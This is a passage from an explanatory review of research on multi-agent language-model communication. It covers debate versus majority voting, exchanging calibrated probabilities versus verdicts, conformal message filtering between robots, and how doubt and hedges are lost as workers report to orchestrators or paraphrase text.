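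On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Accuracy also fell for seven of the ten groups on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, though a group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on the same test. Debate could hurt even when stronger agents outnumbered weaker ones. A group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, for example, lost 8.0 points on CommonsenseQA, 8.2 on MMLU and 6.8 on GSM8K. Groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents and one weaker agent, however, never lost more than 2.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

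More answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. The imbalance in flips could arise even if wrong agents were no more persuasive than right ones. If 80 of 100 answers start out right, and 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones flip, eight become wrong and two become right.

Wynn and colleagues also tested whether agents were sacrificing accuracy for agreement. Political scientists have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when correct answers earn money, so the researchers told the agents that each correct answer would earn a fixed payoff and that their goal was to maximise the total. The prompt did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases they became more common. The agents may have misjudged which answer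 was right, or a promised payoff may have little effect on a language model, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Unlike a vote on first answers, debate also makes agents reconsider, and that alone might help. To test this, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a model answer a question and then revise twice. In the first condition, a debate, each agent read the answers, shortened reasons and stated confidence of the other nine. In the second, the agents revised alone. In the third, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding relevant information. A vote decided the result in all three conditions.

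GSM-Hard contains school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains exam questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average number of tokens read and written per problem.

| Test and model | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | Tokens: debate | Tokens: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
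| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Agents that revised their answers alone beat debating agents in every row and used less than half the tokens, though Llama's differences were small enough to be chance. Some of the other gaps may also depend on the settings. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made Qwen's answers more random, debate went from six points behind on MMLU-Hard to 1.7 points ahead, a lead that could also be chance. The debating agents also saw at most 140 tokens of each other's reasoning, so they may not have seen the step that would have exposed a mistake.

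Ministral's sharp drop in accuracy on GSM-Hard is the clearest case of agents losing answers they already had. They abandoned 70% of their right answers in the last round of debate. In 100 cases, the group succeeded when its agents revised alone but failed after debate. A majority of the debaters had been right at the start in 56 of those cases, so a majority vote before the discussion would have got those 56 right.

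Showing confidence scores could not have helped these agents much, because 79% to 96% of the first-round scores, depending on the model, were exactly 100. After debate on MMLU-Hard, Qwen's right answers averaged only 1.4 points more confidence than its wrong ones, compared with 4.2 points when its agents revised alone. The gap was also narrower after debate for the other two models. So debate made the scores even less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

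Bertalanič and Fortuna blame much of the damage on conformity, since up to 85.5% of debating agents gave the answer that had been most common among their peers. This figure probably overstates conformity, because it seems to count every match, including agents that already held the common answer or reached it by reasoning. Even when the peers were working on unrelated multiple-choice questions, about 24% to 25% of agents matched the most common answer, which is the rate expected by chance with four options.

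### Agents that follow and agents that stay put

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles to track in more detail how agents change their answers. In each puzzle, a knight always tells the truth, a knave always lies and a spy may do either, and the agents must work out each character's role from what the characters say. There were usually three agents, running on small versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and Qwen. The agents first assigned all the roles alone, then discussed one character at a time and revised that character's role before moving on.

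An agent that began a discussion in a correct majority was still right at the end more than 97% of the time. Among agents that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure. Difficulty probably contributes too, because a character whose role most agents get wrong is likely to be hard to identify.

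Wu and colleagues found that agents rarely left a wrong majority for the right answer, but of all the changes they tracked, this one had the strongest positive link with the group's final accuracy. The link was stronger in larger puzzles. Letting the agents see each other's confidence was associated with a gain of only about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Newer models may have the opposite problem and hardly change their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) studied groups of two or three agents running on Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. The agents discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues, with no correct answers. Each agent first answered alone. Then, before each reply, it received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test another agent's position, or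 no instruction about tone.

Tone affected what the agents said much more than what they chose. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in two-agent discussions they switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, and 92% to 97% of final choices matched the initial ones. Qian also secretly told some agents to argue against the message they were answering. Their partners switched in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary discussions.

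Token probabilities suggest one reason for this stability. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8-27B gave its eventual choice an average probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question, and 93.0% when it also saw its own first answer. For Inkling, the average rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. An agent that has already answered can thus look almost certain without any new evidence.

Qian's results weaken the case for having models discuss their answers before voting. If nine out of ten choices stay the same after discussion, a vote at the end will usually give the same result as a vote at the beginning. The results do not show that these models would ignore a correction to a factual error, because the questions asked for opinions, and keeping an opinion isn't a mistake.

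### What a vote cannot do

Voting amplifies whatever answer is most common, including a shared mistake. If five independent agents choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, and adding more agents lowers its accuracy further. Copies of one model are especially prone to shared mistakes, because a question that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the rest.

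Often at least one agent in the group has the right answer even when the vote misses it. *When Debate Helps* (2026) calls these cases "recoverable headroom" and argues that they are where discussion can help. This headroom can be large. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that when ten Llama agents revised alone on MMLU-Hard, at least one had the right answer on 89% of questions, but the right answer won the vote on only 48%. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses among four options. After debate, the share of questions on which any agent had the right answer fell to 69%.

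To estimate what a group could gain if it recognised right answers, Choi and colleagues reran the debate with a rule that froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, six points above the vote. No real system can apply this rule, because it requires knowing the answers in advance. They also tried rules that a real system could use, such as having agents keep any answer that matched the majority. These raised the debate score to about 76%, still slightly below a plain vote.

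Debate does sometimes overturn a wrong majority without such help. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams that mixed different models corrected 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams that used a single model. Some theoretical work also supports debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites Choi and colleagues' proof alongside one by Hu and others, who start from different assumptions and derive conditions under which debate beats the first vote.

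The largest gain after debate comes from Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles. A vote on the agents' first answers gave the correct solution to 17% of puzzles with four characters, compared with 69% for a vote after the debate. For puzzles with eight characters, the vote's accuracy rose from 3% to 36%. Gains this large are hard to reconcile with the claim that voting accounts for nearly all of the benefit of debate. But the procedure also made the agents reconsider the puzzle one character at a time, and a stronger model, such as GPT-5, could break ties. The experiment had no comparison group that took the same steps alone, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from reading other agents' arguments.

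Voting has a more basic limit when agents know different things. Suppose one agent knows that a meeting starts at 3:00 and another knows that it lasts 90 minutes. Neither can work out alone that it ends at 4:30, so a vote between their guesses would be right only by luck. If one told the other what it knew, the other could work out the answer. Most of the experiments that favour voting give every agent the same question and no private information, so the agents have little to tell each other. Qian suggests giving agents different information, environments or tools instead of relying on differences between models, but did not test the idea.

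## The case for exchanging calibrated probabilities

Agents that know different things must share information to combine it, but sending everything is often impractical. One coding agent may have read more files than another can take in at once, and a robot's camera images are useless to an agent that handles only text. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi and colleagues therefore ask which short message helps the next agent most. They compare a verdict, which names only the action the sender thinks best, with a list of probabilities for all possible actions.

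A verdict leaves out how close the decision was. Suppose a company can fill an order unless both of its suppliers are out of stock, and a different agent checks each supplier. Both suppliers are out of stock 22% of the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs 26% of the time. An agent that finds stock knows that the company can fill the order. An agent that finds none still puts the chance at 54% (0.26 out of 0.48). Either way, the agent recommends accepting the order, so its verdict gives the other agent no information, and the company accepts every order, including the 22% it can't fill. If the first agent instead reported a probability of 54% rather than 100%, the second would know that the first supplier had no stock, and could reject the order if its own supplier had none either. Shi and colleagues' simplest example has this structure.

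### From agreement to calibrated conversations

The theory behind this view began with Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann considered two people with the same prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. He proved that if their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

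Aumann uses the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The exchange takes longer if neither person knows how many tosses the other has made, because a single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The rule (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) gives 2/3 for one head in one toss and also for three heads in four tosses. If one person saw a single head and the other saw one head and three tails, they would still report 2/3 and 1/3, but their combined evidence would give 3/7. Aumann's result implies that the two will eventually agree if they keep exchanging updated probabilities.

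Agents that exchange probabilities may still agree on a poor answer. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes two people who each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and want to know whether the bits differ. Each puts the chance at 50%, whatever bit they see. They agree from the start and learn nothing from each other's probabilities, although their two bits together give the answer. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when the two people's information is "substitutable", meaning roughly that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. In the two-bit example, each bit is instead worthless until the other is known.

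Aumann's theorem also assumes perfect reasoners with identical priors, and language models don't fit that description. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with conversation calibration, a condition that a program can check and enforce. Each party's probabilities must remain calibrated when cases are grouped by what the other party said just before.

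Suppose Bob gives 70% on 200 questions and is right on 140 of them, so he is calibrated. On 100 of these questions, Alice had just given the same answer 90%, and it was right 85 times. On the other 100, she had given it 50%, and it was right 55 times. Bob's 70% is too low in the first group and too high in the second because he gives Alice's message too little weight. His errors cancel out, but Alice remembers what she said, so she could make a better forecast than the one he sent her.

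Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties meet this condition over a long series of conversations, their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) messages in all but a fraction δ of conversations. Their final predictions also have a lower squared error than either party's first ones. The limit on messages is a worst case and a weak guarantee in practice, because coming within ten percentage points in 90% of conversations could take 1,000 messages. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for parties that exchange only recommended actions. Sending verdicts can therefore also produce agreement, but it may come before the parties have shared what they know.

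### Why verdicts can stall

Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with a task called chained parity. It uses a row of K random bits, each +1 or −1. One agent, Alice, sees the bits in odd positions, and another, Bob, sees those in even positions. They have to choose between "yes" and "no", and the probability that "yes" is correct is

p = 1/2 + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w_K S_K.

Here Sⱼ is the product of the first j bits, so it is also +1 or −1. The weights w are positive numbers that both agents know. S₁ is the first bit, but every later product includes bits from both agents. The chain stands for reasoning in which each new fact is useful only to someone who already has the preceding result.

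For example, the bits +1, −1 and +1 have running products of +1, −1 and −1. With weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, p = 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so "no" is the better choice.

Alice speaks first. She knows the first and third bits, but the second and third products both depend on Bob's bit, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Those terms average to zero, so she sends 0.70. She could only have sent that number if the first bit were +1, so Bob knows that S₁ is +1. He multiplies it by his own bit, −1, subtracts 0.15 and sends 0.55. Alice learns from the drop that Bob's bit is −1. She can now work out S₃, so she subtracts 0.10 and arrives at 0.45.

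| Message | Sender | Probability of "yes" | Verdict, if agents send only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | yes |
| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | yes |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | yes |

When the agents send only verdicts, Bob can still infer from Alice's "yes" that the first bit is +1. His own probability is again 0.55, so he also sends "yes". He would have sent "yes" if his bit had been +1 too, since his probability would then have been 0.85. Alice therefore learns nothing from his verdict and would learn nothing from further messages, so she stays at 0.70 and repeats her first choice.

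Shi and colleagues prove both results for chains of any length. With exact probabilities, each message adds one bit, and the last message equals the probability that someone who saw all the bits would give. The proof requires each sequence of bits to produce a different probability, so that a listener can recover the bits from the number. With verdicts, if the first weight is larger than the second, every message repeats the first bit. In the three-bit example, the verdict is then the worse choice whenever the second bit is −1 and the third is +1, a quarter of cases.

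Averaged over all the possible bits, agents that exchange probabilities choose correctly 72.5% of the time, and agents that exchange verdicts 70%. The difference is only 2.5 percentage points because the quarter of cases in which agents that exchange verdicts make the worse choice are, in this example, all close decisions, where the better choice is right 55% of the time and the worse one 45%.

The task also suits probabilities unusually well, because each agent's next message always depends on a bit that the other has not seen. If the first weight were zero, Alice would start with 50% whatever her bits were. Bob could not work out S₂ and would also send 50%, so the exchange would stall just as it did for the two people with one random bit each. The probabilities must also be precise. If each weight is half the one before, starting at 0.25, the tenth bit moves the probability by only about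 0.05 percentage points, and an agent that rounds to whole percentages would lose it.

To check whether models could learn such an exchange, Shi and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on chains of 30 bits. Over five rounds, the models that sent probabilities reached the lowest error the theory allows, while those that sent verdicts stopped improving, as predicted.

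### Overconfidence and leaning on the previous speaker

These results assume honest, exact probabilities, which language models often fail to give. Shi and colleagues describe two common distortions in one formula:

report = 1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(q − 1/2).

Here p is the probability the sender should give, and q is the previous speaker's report. The number c sets the sender's confidence, which is accurate at c = 1. Above 1, the sender is overconfident, meaning its reports lie too far from 50%. The number λ measures how far the sender shifts its report towards the previous speaker's beyond what the evidence justifies.

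Suppose the first two weights are 0.20 and 0.05, and Alice has correctly sent 0.70. Bob's bit is −1, so he should send 0.65. But he is overconfident (c = 1.2) and conforms to Alice's estimate (λ = 0.2), so he sends 0.50 + 1.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.72. Alice knows that an honest Bob could send only 0.65 or 0.75. Since 0.72 is closer to 0.75, she wrongly concludes that his bit is +1.

Alice's mistake grows if she uses it in the next step. Suppose the third bit is +1, with a weight of 0.18. The third product is then −1, and the correct probability is 0.65 − 0.18 = 0.47. Because Alice has the wrong sign for the second bit, she adds 0.18 to 0.75 and gets 0.93. She chooses "yes" with high confidence when "no" is slightly better.

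The same bias would have done no harm with a second weight of 0.15. Bob should then have sent 0.55, and his distorted report of 0.60 would still have been much closer to 0.55 than to the alternative, 0.85. In general, Alice misreads one of Bob's two possible bits when |c + λ − 1| times the first weight is greater than c times the second. Distortion is therefore most dangerous when the sender's new evidence is weak compared with the previous speaker's.

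Alice can correct Bob's reports without knowing c or λ if she has a record of past conversations and their outcomes. When she sent 0.70 and Bob replied 0.72, "yes" was correct 65% of the time, and when he replied 0.84, it was correct 75% of the time. She can therefore read 0.72 as 0.65 and 0.84 as 0.75. In practice, a program learns this correction by predicting the outcome from both reports, then passes on the corrected probability. Shi and colleagues prove that with enough data this recovers the honest probability and the guarantee for chained parity.

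The correction needs the previous report as well as the current one, because a sender that relies on others means different things by the same number after different messages. Lin and Hooi scaled each agent's score separately in their debates, and the scaling became much less useful once the agents had talked. Including the previous message is meant to address this problem, but it can't restore information that the sender never transmitted. If Bob always says 95%, or just repeats Alice's number, his report is the same for both values of his bit, so no record of past outcomes can help the receiver tell which value he has.

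### Finding a way through a maze

For a more natural test, Shi and colleagues used a maze task from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). Two agents each receive a map of the same six-by-six maze. About half the cells are hidden on each map, but together the maps show the whole maze. Davidson and colleagues let the agents talk freely. Nearly all of the 32 models they tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when one model had both maps. Some misunderstandings were basic. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row.

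Shi and colleagues replaced free conversation with short messages about whether to move down, right, up or left next. The agents exchanged four messages before each move, and one wrong move ended the maze.

The agents were small transformers first trained on millions of examples. Agents that sent probabilities solved more mazes than agents that sent only verdicts, and they improved with each round, while the verdict-only agents did not. In one case the correct move was down, but the first agent gave 49% to right and 39% to down. A verdict of "right" would have hidden how close the two probabilities were. The second agent gave 89% to down, and the next two messages raised this to 98.5% and then 99.1%.

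Shi and colleagues then distorted the messages with the formula for biased reports. Overconfidence alone made performance fall from round to round. When they also pulled the messages towards the previous report, a correction based on both reports restored nearly all of the lost performance.

Shi and colleagues next tested four pretrained models that had received no special training on mazes: GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. They tested each model ten times on each of 30 mazes. For three of the four, asking for probabilities was no better than asking for verdicts, and sometimes worse. GPT-4.1-mini gained slightly. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities. With every model, this correction at least doubled the average share of mazes solved after four rounds, compared with uncorrected probabilities.

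A small improvement in accuracy per move can double an agent's success rate, because the agent has to get every move right. A path from the top left corner to the bottom right takes at least ten moves. If the moves were independent, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% per move would double the chance of ten correct moves in a row, from 11% to 22%. Even with corrected probabilities, the pretrained models did far worse than the small transformers trained for the task.

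Some of the gain also had little to do with communication. Every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with 50% each for down and right. With GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the learned correction. With GPT-5, the learned correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds. This is the best evidence that a pretrained model gained something from the corrected messages themselves. But the correction also changed the final forecast that determined the move, so the agents could have improved without understanding each other any better.

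Sampling gave mixed results. Shi and colleagues asked the same model for ten answers and sent the share that favoured each move as its probability. For GPT-4.1-mini, this worked better than stated probabilities and came close to the learned correction, but it required ten runs per message. For GPT-5.4-nano, it worked no better than stated probabilities. That model often repeated the same wrong answer, so its sampled probabilities were also overconfident.

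Longer messages did not help either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano received the other agent's full response instead of probabilities alone, they solved almost no mazes. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the complete map, so this result counts against the view that agents should share their reasons. However, the prompts told the models that their moves were timed and to "hurry up", which may have worsened both their explanations and their reading.

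### Filtering messages between robots

A system can also use past outcomes to decide which messages to send. In *CommCP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that does this for two robots exploring simulated homes to answer questions such as "Is the washing machine turned on?" Each robot had three questions of its own and could tell the other about objects that might help. A bad tip could send the other robot to the wrong room.

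When a robot saw an object, the language model LLaMA3-8B compared it with the other robot's target and chose one of four options: the object was the target, closely related to it, not strongly related to it, or too common to be informative. The program sent a message only if the model chose one of the first two options and the token probability of that choice was above a cut-off.

Zhang and colleagues set the cut-offs with a method based on conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. In its standard form, a developer collects labelled examples and records the model's score for the right answer in each. For 95% coverage, the developer picks a cut-off that about 95% of those scores reach. For a new question, the program keeps every answer whose score reaches the cut-off. If new questions resemble the labelled ones, the kept answers include the right one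 at least about 95% of the time. This works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the method uses them only to set and apply the cut-off.

CommCP's filter is much stricter. Zhang and colleagues used labelled pairs of objects from 20 homes and set the cut-offs at the 60th percentile of the scores for "target" and the 82nd for "closely related", so only about 40% and 18% of the scores in the labelled data would pass. A strict cut-off can keep out weak messages, but it loses the usual guarantee that the right answer will be kept, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular message is correct.

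In 70 test homes, CommCP's robots finished their questions in an average of 445 seconds, compared with 594 seconds for robots that explored by a fixed rule and didn't communicate. The two systems also chose where to look differently, so comparing versions of CommCP is a better way to judge the effect of the messages. Without the filter, robots that communicated did about as well as robots that searched in a similar way but didn't communicate. Sending the same number of objects chosen at random also brought little benefit, so the improvement depended on which objects the robots shared, not just on sharing fewer.

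Both approaches use past outcomes to make a message more reliable, but they treat uncertain information differently. Shi and colleagues would pass on a 55% forecast as 55%, since it may be what the next agent needs. CommCP would drop it, which spares the receiver a probable distraction but also removes weak evidence that might have been useful in combination with other evidence. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies conformal prediction later, after a debate, to the whole group's pooled probabilities.

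### Past outcomes, fixed options and stable partners

Learning a correction requires cases where the right answer is eventually known. The theory of conversation calibration assumes that both parties learn the outcome after every conversation, and Shi and colleagues had 100 solved mazes. A weather service or a trading firm learns outcomes every day, but a group of agents that writes research reports may never learn which of its conclusions were wrong.

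The number of cases needed can also be large. For a yes-or-no question, sorting each agent's report into ten ranges gives 100 combinations of current and previous report. Estimating the frequency of "yes" with a standard error of at most ten percentage points takes about 25 cases for each combination, or about 2,500 for all 100. Assuming that similar reports mean similar things makes it possible to learn a correction from fewer cases, but the correction then depends on that assumption.

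The agents also need a list of options to assign probabilities to. A maze has four moves at each step, and CommCP's robots chose from four descriptions, but an open question such as "Why did sales fall?" has no such list. An agent could still give a probability for each claim in its answer, but another agent would then have to decide which claims to rate and whether two differently worded claims mean the same thing. Other ways of expressing uncertainty about a written report avoid some of these problems.

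A correction can go out of date when a partner changes. Suppose Alice has learned to correct for the overconfident Bob with c = 1.2 and λ = 0.2, and a developer then replaces him with a perfectly calibrated model. After Alice sends 0.70, the new Bob correctly replies 0.75, but her old correction changes this to 0.675, adding an error. A new prompt or a different mix of questions could have the same effect. Collina and colleagues' method keeps adjusting as outcomes arrive, and they prove that it works with any partner in the long run. It still needs those outcomes, and the guarantee doesn't cover the first few conversations with a new agent.

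Even a perfectly corrected message is useful only if the receiver updates on it properly. Yoffe and colleagues' agents made little use of an ideal confidence score when it appeared in their prompts. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares models' beliefs with the exact results of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' beliefs were far from the correct probabilities after only a few pieces of evidence. Reasoning narrowed the gap considerably, and Gemma-4-31B's updates were then mostly consistent for up to ten pieces. However, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in strategic games, models became worse at updating as the interaction went on, which is a concern for a method that relies on several rounds of exchange.

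A more basic limit remains even with perfect senders and receivers, because facts may matter only in combination. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) identifies a condition under which exchanging predictions can match the best predictor from a chosen class that uses both parties' information. Roughly, whenever the combined information allows a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one party's information must do so by itself. The two random bits fail this condition because neither bit helps alone.

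*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested such a case with two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-E4B. One agent knew what a customer had ordered, including the type of connector, and the other knew the specifications of the delivered product. They had to decide whether the product was suitable. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with each of the three models. Forwarding the specifications to a single model gave the right answer in all 60. Both Qwen models reported exactly the right probabilities for what they knew, so better calibration would not have helped them.

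Chu and Shen combined the probabilities only once, whereas Shi and colleagues have agents update over several rounds. More rounds might have recovered some of the information about capacity and temperature, which the agents also had to compare. But more rounds would not have shown which connector type an agent saw, because it gives the same probability for both.

Probabilities were enough when the agents' evidence was independent. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents each read a separate sensor to judge whether a machine was faulty. Combining the Qwen models' probabilities gave the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings. Whether to send a probability or the underlying facts therefore depends on how the facts combine. Agents may not know this before they communicate, so one solution is to let the receiver ask for what it needs. When one agent held a table of up to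 64 entries and messages were limited to 64 tokens, a question followed by a reply gave the right answer in all 100 cases with both Qwen models. When that agent instead sent as much of the table as would fit, without knowing the question, the answer was right in 74 cases.

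## The case for changing how a worker reports to an orchestrator

A worker usually reports to its orchestrator once, often without a fixed list of options to which it could assign probabilities. Unless the orchestrator investigates for itself, the report is its only evidence of the worker's doubts.

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (June 2026), Shi and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the maze experiments, use a numerical example to show how a report with room for only one answer hides doubt. A worker chooses between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The program sends the most probable query both times, so the search tool receives the same text. If the receiver estimates the query's reliability from that text alone, it must reach the same estimate in both cases.

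Shi and colleagues call the result "confidence laundering". An uncertain choice ends up looking reliable because of the form it takes. A complete database call looks ready to run, and a filled-in field looks as if someone has checked the value.

Losing the workers' confidence figures matters because checking takes time. Suppose workers return 100 findings, 50 with a confidence of 95% and 50 with a confidence of 36%, and these figures are calibrated. About 2.5 of the high-confidence findings and 32 of the low-confidence ones are wrong. An orchestrator that sees the figures and has time for 50 checks will check the low-confidence half, which contains 32 of the 34.5 wrong findings. If it sees only the findings, and nothing in them looks suspicious, it has to pick 50 at random and will check about 17 of the wrong ones.

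### One doubtful finding, from worker to user

Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented cases. In one, a user asks which country the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born in. The worker's search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. Some pages give Zimmer's birthplace, while others focus on Howard. The worker reports that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany.

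An orchestrator that never saw the search results has no reason to ask about a second composer. It may enter "Germany" in a table or base the next search on it, and the user eventually reads a one-word answer. Howard was born in the United States, so a user who meant Howard, or wanted both composers, gets a wrong or incomplete answer with no hint that the question was ambiguous. Only the worker knew about the ambiguity, which the user could have quickly resolved.

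Doubts that workers leave out of their reports also add up when an orchestrator combines findings. If a conclusion needs three independent findings, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%. An orchestrator that treats each finding as certain will present the conclusion as certain too.

A better report format helps only when the worker has doubts to report. If the worker had overlooked Howard, or had found only pages about Zimmer, it would have had nothing to add.

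### What happens to hedges when agents rewrite text

A worker that reports in prose can write "probably" or "may", but any agent that later paraphrases or summarises the report can drop those words. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. In one example, a radiology report mentions a lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the patient's breastbone. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase attributes the space to the disease without qualification.

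To measure such changes, Belem and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the original and the rewritten text, without saying which was which, and asked which one expressed the main finding with more certainty. They asked twice, swapping the order of the texts the second time, and treated contradictory verdicts as ties. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites that are more or less certain than the original.

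They checked this measure against the judgements of 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. These people agreed with each other only weakly, but GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The measure is therefore more trustworthy for rates across hundreds of texts than for any single pair.

Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The table gives each task's distortion rate in per cent. The last two columns show how many times certainty rose for each time it fell.

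| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news style | Medicine: paraphrase | Medicine: plain language | Rises per fall: science | Rises per fall: medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
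| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it in both science and medicine. In science, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often. In medicine, GPT-5.4-nano tended even more clearly to raise certainty, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

Some of these changes are expected, because a very tentative sentence has more room to become firmer than weaker. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equally large groups of tentative and confident sentences. In science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano made 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences more confident, while the models made 20% to 50% of the confident ones more tentative. If the limits of the scale were the only cause, the two rates should have been about equal.

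Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times in total. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, but certainty kept rising in the medical ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and of 40% after five, while the share that had become less certain barely changed. X-ray reports contain about three times as many words that signal uncertainty as the scientific sentences do, so the models may have had more of them left to remove with each new paraphrase.

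Larger models did not solve the problem. On news-style rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the sentences, compared with Haiku's 74.8%, but GPT-5.4 was no better than its nano version. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty helped somewhat. The average distortion rate fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases. With these instructions, the models raised certainty about as often as they lowered it. Adding such a line to a prompt can therefore remove most of the upward bias, but about two in five rewrites will still misstate how certain the original was.

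Distortion was less common when the models rewrote whole documents. It affected 15% to 25% of the claims in scientific abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in X-ray reports. However, Belem and colleagues did not check their document-level measure against human judgements. Shortening a text may also affect some hedges more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection in Japanese YouTube* (2026) reports that compression tended to remove more conversational hedges than it added formal ones.

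### A hundred handoffs

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 Gemini 3.0 Flash agents and ran each chain 100 times. Each agent received only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent.

In one experiment, agents passed a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries along chains of handoffs. Of the 26 details the researchers tracked, about nine remained at the end, in a text of around 50 words. The name of the city survived in every chain. About half of the hedges were gone after a single handoff, though this figure is rough because the article contained only two. When the last agent rewrote the message for a human reader, it recovered almost nothing that had been lost, because it had no access to the original.

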